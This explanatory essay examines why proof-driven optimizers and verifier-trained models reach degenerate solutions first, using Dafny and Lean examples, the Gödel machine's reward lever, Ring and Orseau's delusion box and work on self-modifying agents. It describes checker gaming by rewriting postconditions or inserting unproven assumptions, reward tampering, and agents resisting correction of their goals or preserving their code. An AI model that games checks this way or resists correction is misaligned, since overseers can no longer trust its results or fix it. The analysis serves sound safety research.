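# Why proof-driven optimizers find degenerate solutions first when a shortcut is easy to prove

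## What is a proof-driven optimizer, and what is a degenerate solution?

A proof-driven optimizer is a search procedure that accepts a candidate only when a formal proof, or another mechanical check, shows that it meets a stated objective. The candidate can be a computer program, a strategy for an agent or a proof of a theorem. The name is a working label, not an established term. It covers program synthesis, verified programming, machine theorem proving and the Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

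A degenerate solution is a candidate that passes the check without doing what the people who wrote the objective wanted. An intended solution passes the check and does what they wanted. Both pass because the checker tests candidates only against the objective as written.

### The parts of the machinery

Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, shows the parts in their simplest form. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (Hinnerichs, Swinkels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a search that starts from a specification of what the user wants and a space of programs, usually defined by a grammar. In the paper's running example, the specification is a table in which input 2 gives 5, 4 gives 17 and 6 gives 37. The grammar allows the input x, the number 1, addition, multiplication, negation and if-then-else. A synthesizer builds expressions from these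 pieces and tests them against the table until one fits, such as x × x + 1. The order in which it tries them matters a great deal, because the number of possible expressions usually grows exponentially with their size.

Every proof-driven optimizer has a version of these parts:

- a space of candidates;
- a specification, the formal statement of what a candidate must satisfy;
- a search, which proposes candidates and often the proofs to go with them;
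- a checker, the program that decides whether a candidate or its proof passes;
- an acceptance rule, which in the simplest case ends the search at the first candidate that passes.

A table of examples is a weak specification, because a program that looks up the three inputs and returns the listed outputs also fits it but is useless on input 8. A proof can do better because it can cover every input. Two kinds of software check such proofs.

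A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification on all inputs. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. Its users write preconditions (marked `requires`), which must hold before a piece of code runs, and postconditions (marked `ensures`), which must hold when it finishes. *SpecRL* (2026) gives the example of a method `Max` that looks for the largest number in an array of natural numbers. Its precondition is that the array is not empty, and its postcondition is that the result is at least as large as every element. The verifier turns the code and specification into proof obligations, which are logical conditions that must all hold, and passes them to an automatic solver. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone must usually help the solver by adding annotations such as loop invariants,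 which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop.

On its own, the postcondition of `Max` is too weak to rule out a method that returns the sum of the array, since a sum of natural numbers is never smaller than any one of them.

A proof assistant is a program in which people or other programs write mathematical statements and their proofs in a formal language. The most relevant one here is Lean, whose trusted core, the kernel, checks the finished proof. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) contrasts Lean, where the writer has to construct the proof explicitly, with Dafny, where the writer supplies compact hints and the solver does much of the remaining proof work.

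Researchers now also use both kinds of checker to train language models. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method in which a model receives a fixed reward if its answer passes an automatic check and nothing otherwise. The paper's checks covered mathematical answers and instruction following. If a program verifier or Lean's kernel replaces them, the training run becomes a proof-driven optimizer in a looser sense. The run continues after the first success, and each accepted output makes similar outputs more likely, so a shortcut that the model finds early can crowd out other solutions.

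### A correct proof of a useless program

Suppose someone wants a sorting routine and asks only that its output be in order. The University of Maryland's *Sorting*, a page of course notes on Dafny, defines `Ordered` for lists of integers by cases. The empty list is ordered, and so is a list with one element. A longer list is ordered if its first element is no greater than its second and everything after the first element is ordered too. The following program meets the request (`Nil` is the empty list):

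```
function Sort(xs: IntList): IntList
  ensures Ordered(Sort(xs))
{
  Nil
}
```

The proof takes one step, because `Nil` is ordered by definition, whatever `xs` was. The proof is correct, and the program satisfies its specification on every possible input even though it throws away the user's data.

A routine that actually sorts needs a longer proof. Insertion sort takes the elements one at a time and puts each into its place in a list that is already in order. To show that the result is ordered, the Maryland notes use induction over the input, which requires a lemma that inserting an element into an ordered list leaves it ordered. This proof is small by the standards of verified software, but it is longer than the one-step proof for the empty list, so a search that tries short proofs first will reach the empty list before insertion sort.

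The well-known remedy is to require that a sorting function return the same elements it received. The notes do this by requiring every value to occur as often in the output as in the input. *Loop invariants* (2012) likewise requires the final array to be sorted and to be a permutation of the original. With both conditions in place, returning the empty list fails on every non-empty input, and the proof for insertion sort grows from two lemmas to four.

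Sorting in place would not have closed the gap. *Loop invariants* covers routines that sort an array in place, which cannot return an array shorter than the input. If the permutation condition were missing, such a routine could still satisfy the remaining conditions by copying the first element into every position.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a very similar real case, from an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Labs of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. The researchers gave GenProg a buggy sorting program and tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no elements out of order. The evaluation used tests rather than proofs, but the same patch would have passed if GenProg had been required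 to prove that the output was in order.

Tan reports a case with a real verifier. A programming task called Cowbell Packing had reached Dafny with a postcondition that required only a non-negative result, and the one-line body `result := 0` verified. Tan puts the general point as an implication:

verified(a) ⇒ a ⊨ φ_given

If the verifier passes the program file *a*, then *a* satisfies the specification in that file. But *a* may or may not satisfy φ_intended, the specification that the people who set the task had in mind.

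### Three faults that look alike

The user sees only an accepted candidate that does not do the job. The cause can be a wrong objective, a wrong formalization or a faulty checker, and the sorting routine can go wrong in each of these ways.

The **objective is wrong** when the user believes that sorting only means putting elements in order, or that this is a good enough stand-in, and the Dafny code accurately expresses that belief. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. This example has the same fault as the sorting specification, although it didn't involve a proof.

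**Wrong formalization.** The user correctly asked for a rearrangement of the input in ascending order, but whoever translated the request into Dafny left out the requirement that the output be a rearrangement. Translating an informal problem into a formal statement is called formalization. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and their variants, and traced most defects to this step. Some defects come from quirks of the language. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a formula that looks right to a mathematician can mean something else. In other cases the hypotheses contradict one another, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning that it is true only because its conditions never hold.

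**Faulty checker.** The objective and its formal statement are right, but the checker accepts something that is not a proof of that statement. A routine that returns its input unchanged could then be certified as producing sorted output. Lean's kernel has had such bugs. The Lean Language Reference, in *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, describes one, fixed in that release, that malicious code could use to make the kernel accept a proof of False or any other theorem.

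Cheating a checker rarely requires a kernel bug. Ma and colleagues describe two other ways to do it. A candidate can include an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof, or it can rewrite the postcondition in its own file to be trivially true. In the second case, the verifier proves the rewritten postcondition instead of the specification the candidate was supposed to meet. Both cases count here as a faulty checker, because the check as a whole passed a candidate without a proof of the stated objective.

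When the objective or the formalization is wrong, the proof is still sound, so a second kernel, or even a perfect one, would also accept the empty list. A bad proof gets through only when the checker is faulty. Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues observe that reviewing problem statements will not fix a kernel bug, and restricting proof techniques will not restore a missing hypothesis.

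It can be impossible to tell from the code alone whether the objective or the formalization was wrong. The Dafny file with the empty list and its proof would be the same in either case, so you also need to know what the user asked for.

Mathematicians now use a similar list to check machine-written proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relates the checks that followed to four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. They are whether the Lean statement means the same as the hypothesis in ordinary mathematics, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is the one announced, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in the kernel. The first question concerns the formalization,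 and the others concern the checking. The code passed, but none of the four questions tests for a wrong objective. There is a little room for one here, because mathematicians also want to understand why the hypothesis is true, and the checks do not explain the proof.

### The claim

The claim examined here is about the order in which a search finds solutions. Suppose the search tries pairs, each made up of a candidate and a proof that it meets the specification, in order of how much effort it takes to write both down. It starts with the pair that takes the least effort and stops at the first that passes. Ignoring ties, it returns a degenerate solution exactly when some degenerate solution and an acceptable proof of it take less effort to write down than any intended solution and an acceptable proof of it.

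Put that way, the claim is close to arithmetic, but its condition may not hold in practice. One reason to expect it to hold is that a shortcut's success tends to depend on fewer facts than an intended solution's does. *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's paper on the self-rewriting program, shows how short a proof of success can be. In an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever brings maximal reward, very simple axioms can allow a short proof that the machine should stop its unrewarding set-up phase and start pressing. Pressing the lever correctly meets the objective in that example, and would be a shortcut only if the people who set the reward wanted something else. Real searches also need not try the easiest proofs first. A language model trained on human code may well propose an ordinary sorting algorithm before it proposes an empty list, even though the empty list has the shorter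 proof.

With a faulty checker the same comparison applies, except that "acceptable proof" has to mean whatever the checker lets through.

A shortcut is "easy to prove" when the proof that it succeeds is simple, however hard the task itself is. For example, scheduling a thousand exams so that no student has two at once can be very hard. But if the specification forbids clashes and doesn't require every exam to appear, an empty timetable satisfies it, and the proof takes one line.

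Not every degenerate solution is easy to prove. An insertion sort that silently drops duplicates is wrong, but it still returns an ordered list. Proving that its output is ordered takes much the same induction as it does for a correct insertion sort, so a search ordered by proof length is not especially likely to find the faulty version first.

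## Where does the reward-lever example come from?

The reward lever comes from the theory of the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. An obvious concern is that the program might never find such a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) addresses this concern and presents the lever as a favorable example, in an environment where the program could find a proof easily. The passage is in section 4.4 of the fifth version, dated December 2006. Other writers later asked what such an agent would do if it could get high reward without doing the work that the reward was meant to encourage.

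### How the machine works

A Gödel machine has a single life, which runs in time steps from 1 to T. At each step the hardware performs one elementary operation, which changes the machine's memory, s, and may also change the environment, Env. Part of the memory holds inputs from the environment, including a number r(t), the reward at step t. In the standard version the goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the rest of the machine's life:

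u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here u is the utility and E_μ is the expected value under μ, a probability distribution over the environment's possible responses. The machine may know only that μ belongs to a certain set. Schmidhuber also allows other formally defined utility functions, such as one based on worst-case performance.

The machine starts with a program, p, that has two parts. One acts in the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is the proof searcher. A rewrite can replace both, so the machine can also change how it searches for proofs.

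The searcher needs premises if it is to prove anything about its own future, and p contains them as axioms:

- **Hardware axioms** describe how the memory changes from one step to the next. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a counter that points to the current instruction goes up by one unless a particular bit signals a jump.
- **Reward axioms** set the costs of operations and the values of inputs. In another example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory read 11, and only external inputs can change those bits.
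- **Environment axioms** restrict how the environment can respond to the machine's outputs. They can be as loose as "some computable process" or as tight as a complete prediction.
- **The remaining axioms** cover arithmetic and probability, the initial contents of the memory and the utility function.

The initial contents of the memory include p, so p has to contain a description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that this is possible because a program can print its own text.

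The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, which write the proofs. By default, it gives the shorter programs more time. A proof technique has six instructions for working on a proof. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, or delete a line to free memory. It can read part of the memory and record the contents as a theorem, because the observation establishes that the statement is true. It can put a candidate replacement for p into a slot called `switchprog`, and it can call `check()`, which examines the last line of the proof. No other instruction can alter a proof, so an invalid step can't get in. If the hardware behaves as described, the design rules out a faulty checker.

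What `check()` looks for is a statement of one particular form, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

`switchbit` is a single bit that starts at 0, and t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The left side is the utility of transferring control to `switchprog` at t₁. The right side is the utility of keeping p running, which continues the search for other replacements. When the last line of a proof has this form, `check()` checks that there is still time before t₁, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control. The new program can then overwrite everything except hardware-reserved memory such as the clock.

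### In what sense the rewrite is optimal

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem assumes a formalizable utility function and consistent axioms. Under those assumptions, whenever the machine rewrites itself because it has proved a target theorem, switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different replacement. So the machine does not greedily take a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would have higher utility, even though the target theorem mentions only one replacement program.

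The proof depends on the utility of not switching including the value of whatever p would find later. If `switchbit` stays at 0, p keeps searching and may later switch to another replacement it finds. If waiting were worth more than switching now, the left side of the inequality would not be larger, and the machine could not have proved that it was.

Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 steps and earns no reward while it searches. One lever gives a reward of 0.5 per step and another gives 1. At step 100, the searcher evaluates a program that would press the poorer lever for the remaining 900 steps, earning 0.5 × 900 = 450. If p would otherwise switch to the better lever at step 200, waiting would yield 800, so the target theorem for the poorer lever is false. If p would not switch to the better lever until step 800, waiting would yield only 200, so it is better to switch to the poorer lever now.

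"Globally optimal" therefore means only that the replacement is better than continuing this particular search in the time left. A better program may well exist.

The proof also relies on whatever the machine can prove being true, which consistency alone does not guarantee. Consistent axioms can still misdescribe the world. A machine with a false axiom about which lever gives more reward could prove the wrong target theorem and switch to the wrong lever. The theorem also takes u as given, so it does not show that u measures what the designers wanted.

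Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥ in the target theorem. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse. This guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting.

### The lever passage

The machine may still never rewrite itself. Schmidhuber accepts that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits it. Any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. One can even construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove a target theorem.

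In Section 4.4, Schmidhuber discusses how difficult target theorems are to prove. He says the difficulty depends on the task and the axioms, and he uses the lever as an example of an easy case. The machine in the example starts with AIXI(t,l), a problem solver developed by Marcus Hutter that is close to optimal in theory if one ignores fixed overhead. That overhead includes a very long set-up phase, during which the machine earns no reward. The utility function above counts that loss, so in the lever environment a short proof can show that the machine should abandon the set-up phase and start pressing the lever.

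Schmidhuber meant the passage as reassurance. It shows that a machine can sometimes prove an improvement even on a starting method with a strong optimality guarantee. He does not mention any other job that the machine neglects in order to press the lever.

Schmidhuber gives another reason for optimism in the same section, unrelated to the lever example. To prove a target theorem, the machine only has to show which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either. For example, he thinks it may be easy to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile if it would make part of the proof searcher run twice as fast and take a negligible part of the machine's life to carry out.

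The objection Schmidhuber considers comes from Rice's theorem. In its usual form, the theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all such functions have it or none do. Schmidhuber writes that if one takes this notion of triviality to the extreme, perhaps only trivial improvements are provably useful.

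Schmidhuber replies that scientists do not use "trivial" in this sense, and that many theorems they regard as substantial are trivial by Rice's standard. Rice's theorem also concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. In many cases between the obviously easy and the obviously hopeless, nobody knows in advance whether a provable improvement exists. Human researchers normally have to find out, and Schmidhuber claims that the machine could do this for itself.

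The reply to Rice is sound. His theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that insertion sort returns an ordered list. The appeal to a limited life is weaker. A machine that receives one bit per step for 300 steps could see any of 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) input sequences, and a proof that checked them one at a time would be finite but too long for anyone to complete. Pressing the lever avoids this difficulty because one short argument covers the machine's whole future.

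### The forum reading of 2011

The lever came up again on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in a discussion following the post *AI reflection problem*. The post, dated 27 November 2011 (GreaterWrong, 2011), was about how an AI could trust its own proofs enough to modify itself based on them. It was prompted by a talk that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had given that year.

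One commenter set that problem aside and asked whether a Gödel machine would ever make a rewrite. The commenter reasoned that, by the Global Optimality Theorem, the utility of keeping the old code already accounts for every later improvement, so the first rewrite is likely to look like an immediate jump to the optimum. If the first rewrite has to be that good, the proof search might run forever without finding it.

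In simple cases the search does end. The commenter's example was a lever that sets the reward to its maximum. The machine can easily prove that always pressing the lever is at least as good as any other rewrite it might find. The commenter adds that the machine then never upgrades its proof checker, because it goes straight to the best strategy. The process was meant to produce a series of ever better programs, but here it stops after one step.

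The commenter was less hopeful about harder cases, where the best strategy is uncomputable, or is computable but can't be proved best from the machine's axioms. The commenter saw no reason why the search should ever end in such cases, and had found no convincing answer in Schmidhuber's writings. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, seemed to be only one of many possible obstacles.

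This reading is right about the lever but slightly overstates the theorem. The target theorem requires proof only that a program beats continued search, not that it is the best possible. In the two-lever example, a slow searcher was right to choose the poorer lever. The first rewrite also doesn't have to be the last. Schmidhuber describes a case in which the new program leaves p intact and returns control to it, and the searcher then looks for a second target theorem with help from the proof technique that found the first.

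The worry about harder cases still applies after this correction. To prove that a switch is better than continued search, the machine needs an upper limit on what continued search could achieve, and that depends on programs it has not found yet. With the lever, the machine already has this limit, because nothing can yield more than the maximum reward. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, later found that agents reasoning from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can fail to justify even obviously correct changes to themselves.

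A commenter in the thread argued that requiring absolute proof is a severe limit in itself. Such a machine could not use RSA, a common encryption method, even provisionally without first proving that nobody can break it. The commenter conceded that the Gödel machine avoids some of the difficulties with Löb's theorem, because it compares the new design directly with the old one.

The commenter then proposed a simpler design, with a program O that acts in the world and a separate program M that searches for proofs. Whenever M proves that another program would achieve higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with that program and keeps searching. It stops when it proves that the current O is optimal. M cannot modify itself, which should make the system easier to reason about, but O can still become a self-modifying program if that is useful.

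The separation would not solve the lever problem, however. Once O is a program that always presses the lever, M can prove that O is optimal and stop. The commenter also pointed out that M's model places both programs outside the world they act on, so O could destroy the hardware they run on without M predicting it.

### The delusion box

In the forum example, pressing the lever is the best strategy. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, published the same year (2011), Ring and Orseau dealt with the case where the designers wanted something else. They imagined a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs, and called it the delusion box. Mark Ring worked at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber had developed the Gödel machine.

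The box sits between the world and the agent, and everything the agent observes passes through it, including the reward. At each step the agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a short program for the box to run. At first the box passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace the reward with 1, the highest possible value, whatever happens in the world.

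Ring and Orseau worked with idealized agents modelled on AIXI. These agents choose the action with the highest expected utility and do not need proofs. A reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward it receives, will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. P(DB) is the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ is the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. The values below are scaled so that full reward throughout equals 1.

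If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it receives full reward. If there is no box, it still receives at least 0. So:

value of using the box > P(DB) · 1

If the agent does not try to use the box, it gets r̄ if the box exists. Ring and Orseau are generous about the other case and allow the agent full reward if there is no box:

value of not using it < P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄)

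Using the box is certainly better once the lower limit in the first line reaches the upper limit in the second. That happens when P(DB) · (2 − r̄) exceeds 1, or

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. At a probability of 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.7, and not using it is worth at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The real switching point may be lower, because the derivation assumes the best possible result for honest work in a world without a box. If honest work earned 0.5 in either world, the agent would prefer the box at any probability above 0.5.

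For a goal-seeking agent, the length of the shortcut matters as well. Ring and Orseau considered an agent that gets utility once, when its observations show that it has achieved the goal. The amount halves with each step that passes before then. Suppose the honest route takes 10 steps, but the box can produce a convincing sequence of observations in 3. The agent will use the box if the probability that the box exists is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. An agent that gets utility from predicting its inputs correctly also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

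Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. Its utility comes from ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from inputs it has written itself. So whether an agent uses the box constantly depends on its objective, and a capable agent need not do so. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as full theorems.

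Ring and Orseau note in a one-line footnote that the Gödel machine, despite its proof requirement, would not prevent the agent from using the box. They give no argument, but one follows from the machine's definition. Its utility is a sum of reward inputs, so if a rewrite makes the box deliver the maximum reward at every step, the gain in utility is real and a proof of that gain is correct. Schmidhuber's example of a reward axiom, in which only external inputs can change the reward bits, would not help. The box alters the signal before it reaches the machine, so the false reward still arrives as an external input.

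The footnote does not show that a Gödel machine would always find the box, because the machine can prove that using the box would increase its reward only if its axioms and observations describe the box well enough. Without such a description, the proof requirement could prevent the machine from using the box, but it could equally prevent useful changes whose benefits are hard to prove.

Ring and Orseau also considered what happens after an agent has secured its reward. They let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, and studied a special case where the only alternative to the original agent is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its own reward to 0. With the box in place, the original agent gets full reward as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its code.

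### Which kinds of self-modification are harmless?

An agent that can rewrite itself also seems able to succeed easily by changing its objective to one that is always satisfied. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would do this. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1.

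Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of value function:

| Value function | Utility function used to judge the future | Behaviour the agent expects from itself | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Present or modified policy, with the same result | Seeks it |
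| Ignorant | The one it has now | Present policy, even after a modification | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The policy it will really have | Avoids harmful changes |

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, so a utility of 1 at every step totals 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Good chess earns an average of 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. After the command, the agent would no longer care how it played and would earn 0.1 per step by the original measure, for a total of 1.

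A hedonistic agent compares 10 with 5 and gives the command. A realistic agent compares 1 with 5 and keeps playing chess. An ignorant agent assumes that it will play just as well afterwards, so it compares 5 with 5 and may or may not give the command. Everitt and colleagues proved the general versions of these results. In particular, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will keep choosing actions that are optimal under its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches, even if it changes its policy.

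By this classification the Gödel machine appears to be realistic, because its target theorem uses the current utility function to compare what would really happen after the switch with what would happen without it. To replace u with the constant 1, the machine would have to prove that the rewrite was worthwhile under the old u, and in the chess example it could not.

That does not remove the lever. In the chess example, the original utility at each step is the reward the agent receives. The agent could leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program so that it gives a reward of 1 at every step. By the original measure this is worth 10, twice as much as good chess, so a realistic agent would choose it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their result shows only that the agent will not change its utility function. It does not rule out tampering with the chess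 program or with the inputs that the utility function evaluates. They refer to Ring and Orseau's model for that kind of tampering.

A realistic value function can even make the problem harder to fix. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to change a wrong initial utility function. The property that stops the agent from adopting an empty goal would also lead it to defend a goal that contains a reward lever.

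They see more promise in changing what the utility function measures. In reinforcement learning the utility is just the latest reward, but a more general utility function can also depend on the agent's own actions, so it could give a low score to a history in which the agent tampers with its reward. Schmidhuber's design allows this because it accepts any utility function that someone can formalize, but it is difficult to write a formula that identifies every form of tampering. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, later listed wireheading (interference with the reward signal), delusion boxes and misspecified reward functions as separate sources of misalignment, and described ways to remove each of them.

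## Why is the shortcut easier to prove optimal than the intended solution?

A proof that a strategy is optimal must show that the strategy achieves some value v (attainment) and that no strategy achieves more than v (the upper bound).

A reward lever makes the upper bound trivial. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and N steps remain. The proof that always pressing the lever is optimal then takes two lines:

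- Attainment: each press brings a reward of 1, so N presses bring N.
- Upper bound: no step can bring more than 1, so no strategy can bring more than N.

The shortcut is easier to prove optimal because it reaches the objective's cap, the highest value the objective can take by definition. No other strategy can score higher, including those nobody has thought of, so the proof doesn't need to examine them individually. If a strategy falls short of the cap, a proof that it is optimal has to rule out every other strategy that might do better. This argument follows from definitions, not experiments, and it doesn't establish how often real objectives allow such shortcuts.

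If the lever earns N and the intended work earns N/2, the intended solution is not optimal under that objective, so a prover with true axioms will never prove that it is. The difficulty of proving an upper bound matters when there is no lever and the intended solution is the best one available but still falls short of the cap. The intended solution is then optimal, but the proof may be very hard to find. A prover that works through many tasks will therefore tend to succeed on the ones that contain levers.

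Specifications like those in Dafny are pass/fail, so we can score a program 1 if it meets the specification and 0 if it doesn't. No program can score above 1, so the upper bound is immediate for both the shortcut and the intended solution. The proofs differ only in how hard it is to show that the program scores 1. In the sorting example, a program that returns the empty list scores 1, and so does insertion sort, but the first proof takes one step and the second needs an induction.

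### What an upper bound can cost

Schmidhuber gives the traveling salesman problem as an example of a Gödel machine task in which no strategy reaches a reward cap by definition. The machine receives a map of places linked by routes of various lengths and has until time T to find a round trip through all of them. Its only reward is 1 divided by the length of the best trip found. Proving that a trip is optimal requires showing that no other trip is shorter.

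Showing that a solution achieves a certain value can take far less work than proving that no solution does better. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes the search for the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the table of walking times in December 2024 and within an hour had a tour that was later shown to be within 0.1% of the optimum. The next day he had a better one, of 15,386,177 seconds. Anyone can check that figure by adding up 81,998 walking times. Proving that no tour is shorter took until the following year, and the whole computation used roughly 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

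The team could not check the tours one by one, because there are about as many as a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998*. Instead, their program also allowed fractional tours, which can send half a traveler down each of two roads. Real tours were still allowed, so the length of the shortest fractional tour was a lower limit on the length of any real one. The program then raised this limit by adding rules that every real tour satisfies. When the rules did not raise it enough, the program split the problem in two, for example into tours that use a certain road and tours that avoid it. The final search tree had 2,121 subproblems.

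Complexity theory separates the two claims in a similar way. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly. coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. A certificate is short if its length grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Whether a tour of at most 100 kilometers exists is an NP question, and the tour is the certificate. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) makes the same division for a broad family of optimization problems. A solution certifies that a value is attainable, while checking a bound on the value of every solution is a typical coNP problem.

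Checking whether a given tour is the shortest is coNP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any other problem in coNP. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved this first, and De Biasi (2014) gives a new proof in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete*. Li and Hai (2026) conclude in *CASP* that when it is coNP-hard to check that no better solution exists, no sound proof system has short, quickly checkable optimality proofs for every instance of the problem unless NP = coNP. Most researchers expect NP and coNP to differ, but nobody has proved it.

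This barrier concerns the worst case, and particular instances can still have short proofs. Li and Hai tried to simplify vertex cover problems, where the goal is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every link in a network, by fixing some nodes with a checkable argument. The method simplified only 12 of 97 real networks. A related certificate proved optimality in all 37 cases in a standard set of facility-location problems, where the goal is to choose sites that serve customers at the lowest cost.

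Linear programming is the best-known kind of optimization in which the upper bound always has a short proof. Suppose a workshop wants to make as many items as possible. A chair takes one hour of sawing and two of painting, a table takes two hours of sawing and one of painting, and the workshop has six hours for each job. With x chairs and y tables, the limits are:

x + 2y ≤ 6

2x + y ≤ 6

Two chairs and two tables make four items. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and dividing by 3 gives x + y ≤ 4, so no plan makes more. Duality theory guarantees that every linear program with an optimum has a combination of limits that proves the optimum cannot be beaten. *Duality Gap, Computational Complexity and NP Completeness* (2010) accordingly places problems with tight duality, where the two bounds meet, in both NP and coNP. Finding the optimum has also become easier in theory. In *The poly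 Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

An intended solution that scores below a cap may therefore still have an easy optimality proof if the problem has enough structure, but that proof doesn't follow from the definition of the objective alone.

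### The order in which universal search finds proofs

The length of a proof matters only if the search favors short ones. The Gödel machine's proof searcher does, because it uses a version of universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's method runs candidate programs and tests their results. Schmidhuber points out that this cannot work directly for an agent built to maximize its lifetime reward, because fully testing one strategy would take the agent's whole life. His machine instead searches for proofs, which can predict the result of a test without running it.

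The search gives each proof technique w a probability based on its length:

P(w) = K^(−length of w)

Each extra instruction divides a program's probability by K, the number of instructions in the programming language. No complete program may be the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.

In phase i, the search runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. If none succeeds, phase i + 1 doubles each technique's step limit and adds some less probable ones.

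Now suppose that w needs t(w) steps to produce an acceptable proof. It succeeds in the first phase where 2^i · P(w) is at least t(w), or in other words where 2^i is at least t(w)/P(w). Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, and all earlier phases together take less than that. Because the phases double in size, 2^i for this phase is less than twice t(w)/P(w). Leaving aside overhead, the total time before w succeeds is therefore less than

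4 · t(w)/P(w)

Schmidhuber states this bound without the constant, as O(t(w)/P(w)).

Suppose a language has two instructions, so K = 2. A technique for the lever has length 20, and one for the intended solution has length 60. Each technique takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps.

| | Lever | Intended solution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability P(w) | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ |
| t(w)/P(w) | 2³⁰ | 2⁷⁰ |
| Phase in which it succeeds | 30 | 70 |
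| Longest possible search | about 2 × 10⁹ steps | about 2 × 10²¹ steps |
| At a billion steps per second | 2 seconds | 75,000 years |

The bounds differ by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², although one technique is only three times as long as the other. The actual times may be shorter, because many programs halt before using all their allotted steps. The shorter technique is still certain to come first, because the longer one does not get 1,024 steps until phase 70.

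Running time also affects the order. When K = 2, the base-2 logarithm of t(w)/P(w) is the length of w plus log₂ t(w). *Algorithmic Information Theory* calls the smallest such sum for a given output its Levin complexity. Under this measure, a technique that is ten instructions longer than another still comes first if it is more than 1,024 times as fast. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues show in *Frontier Search* that a search can use other trade-offs, which favor short programs or fast ones more strongly.

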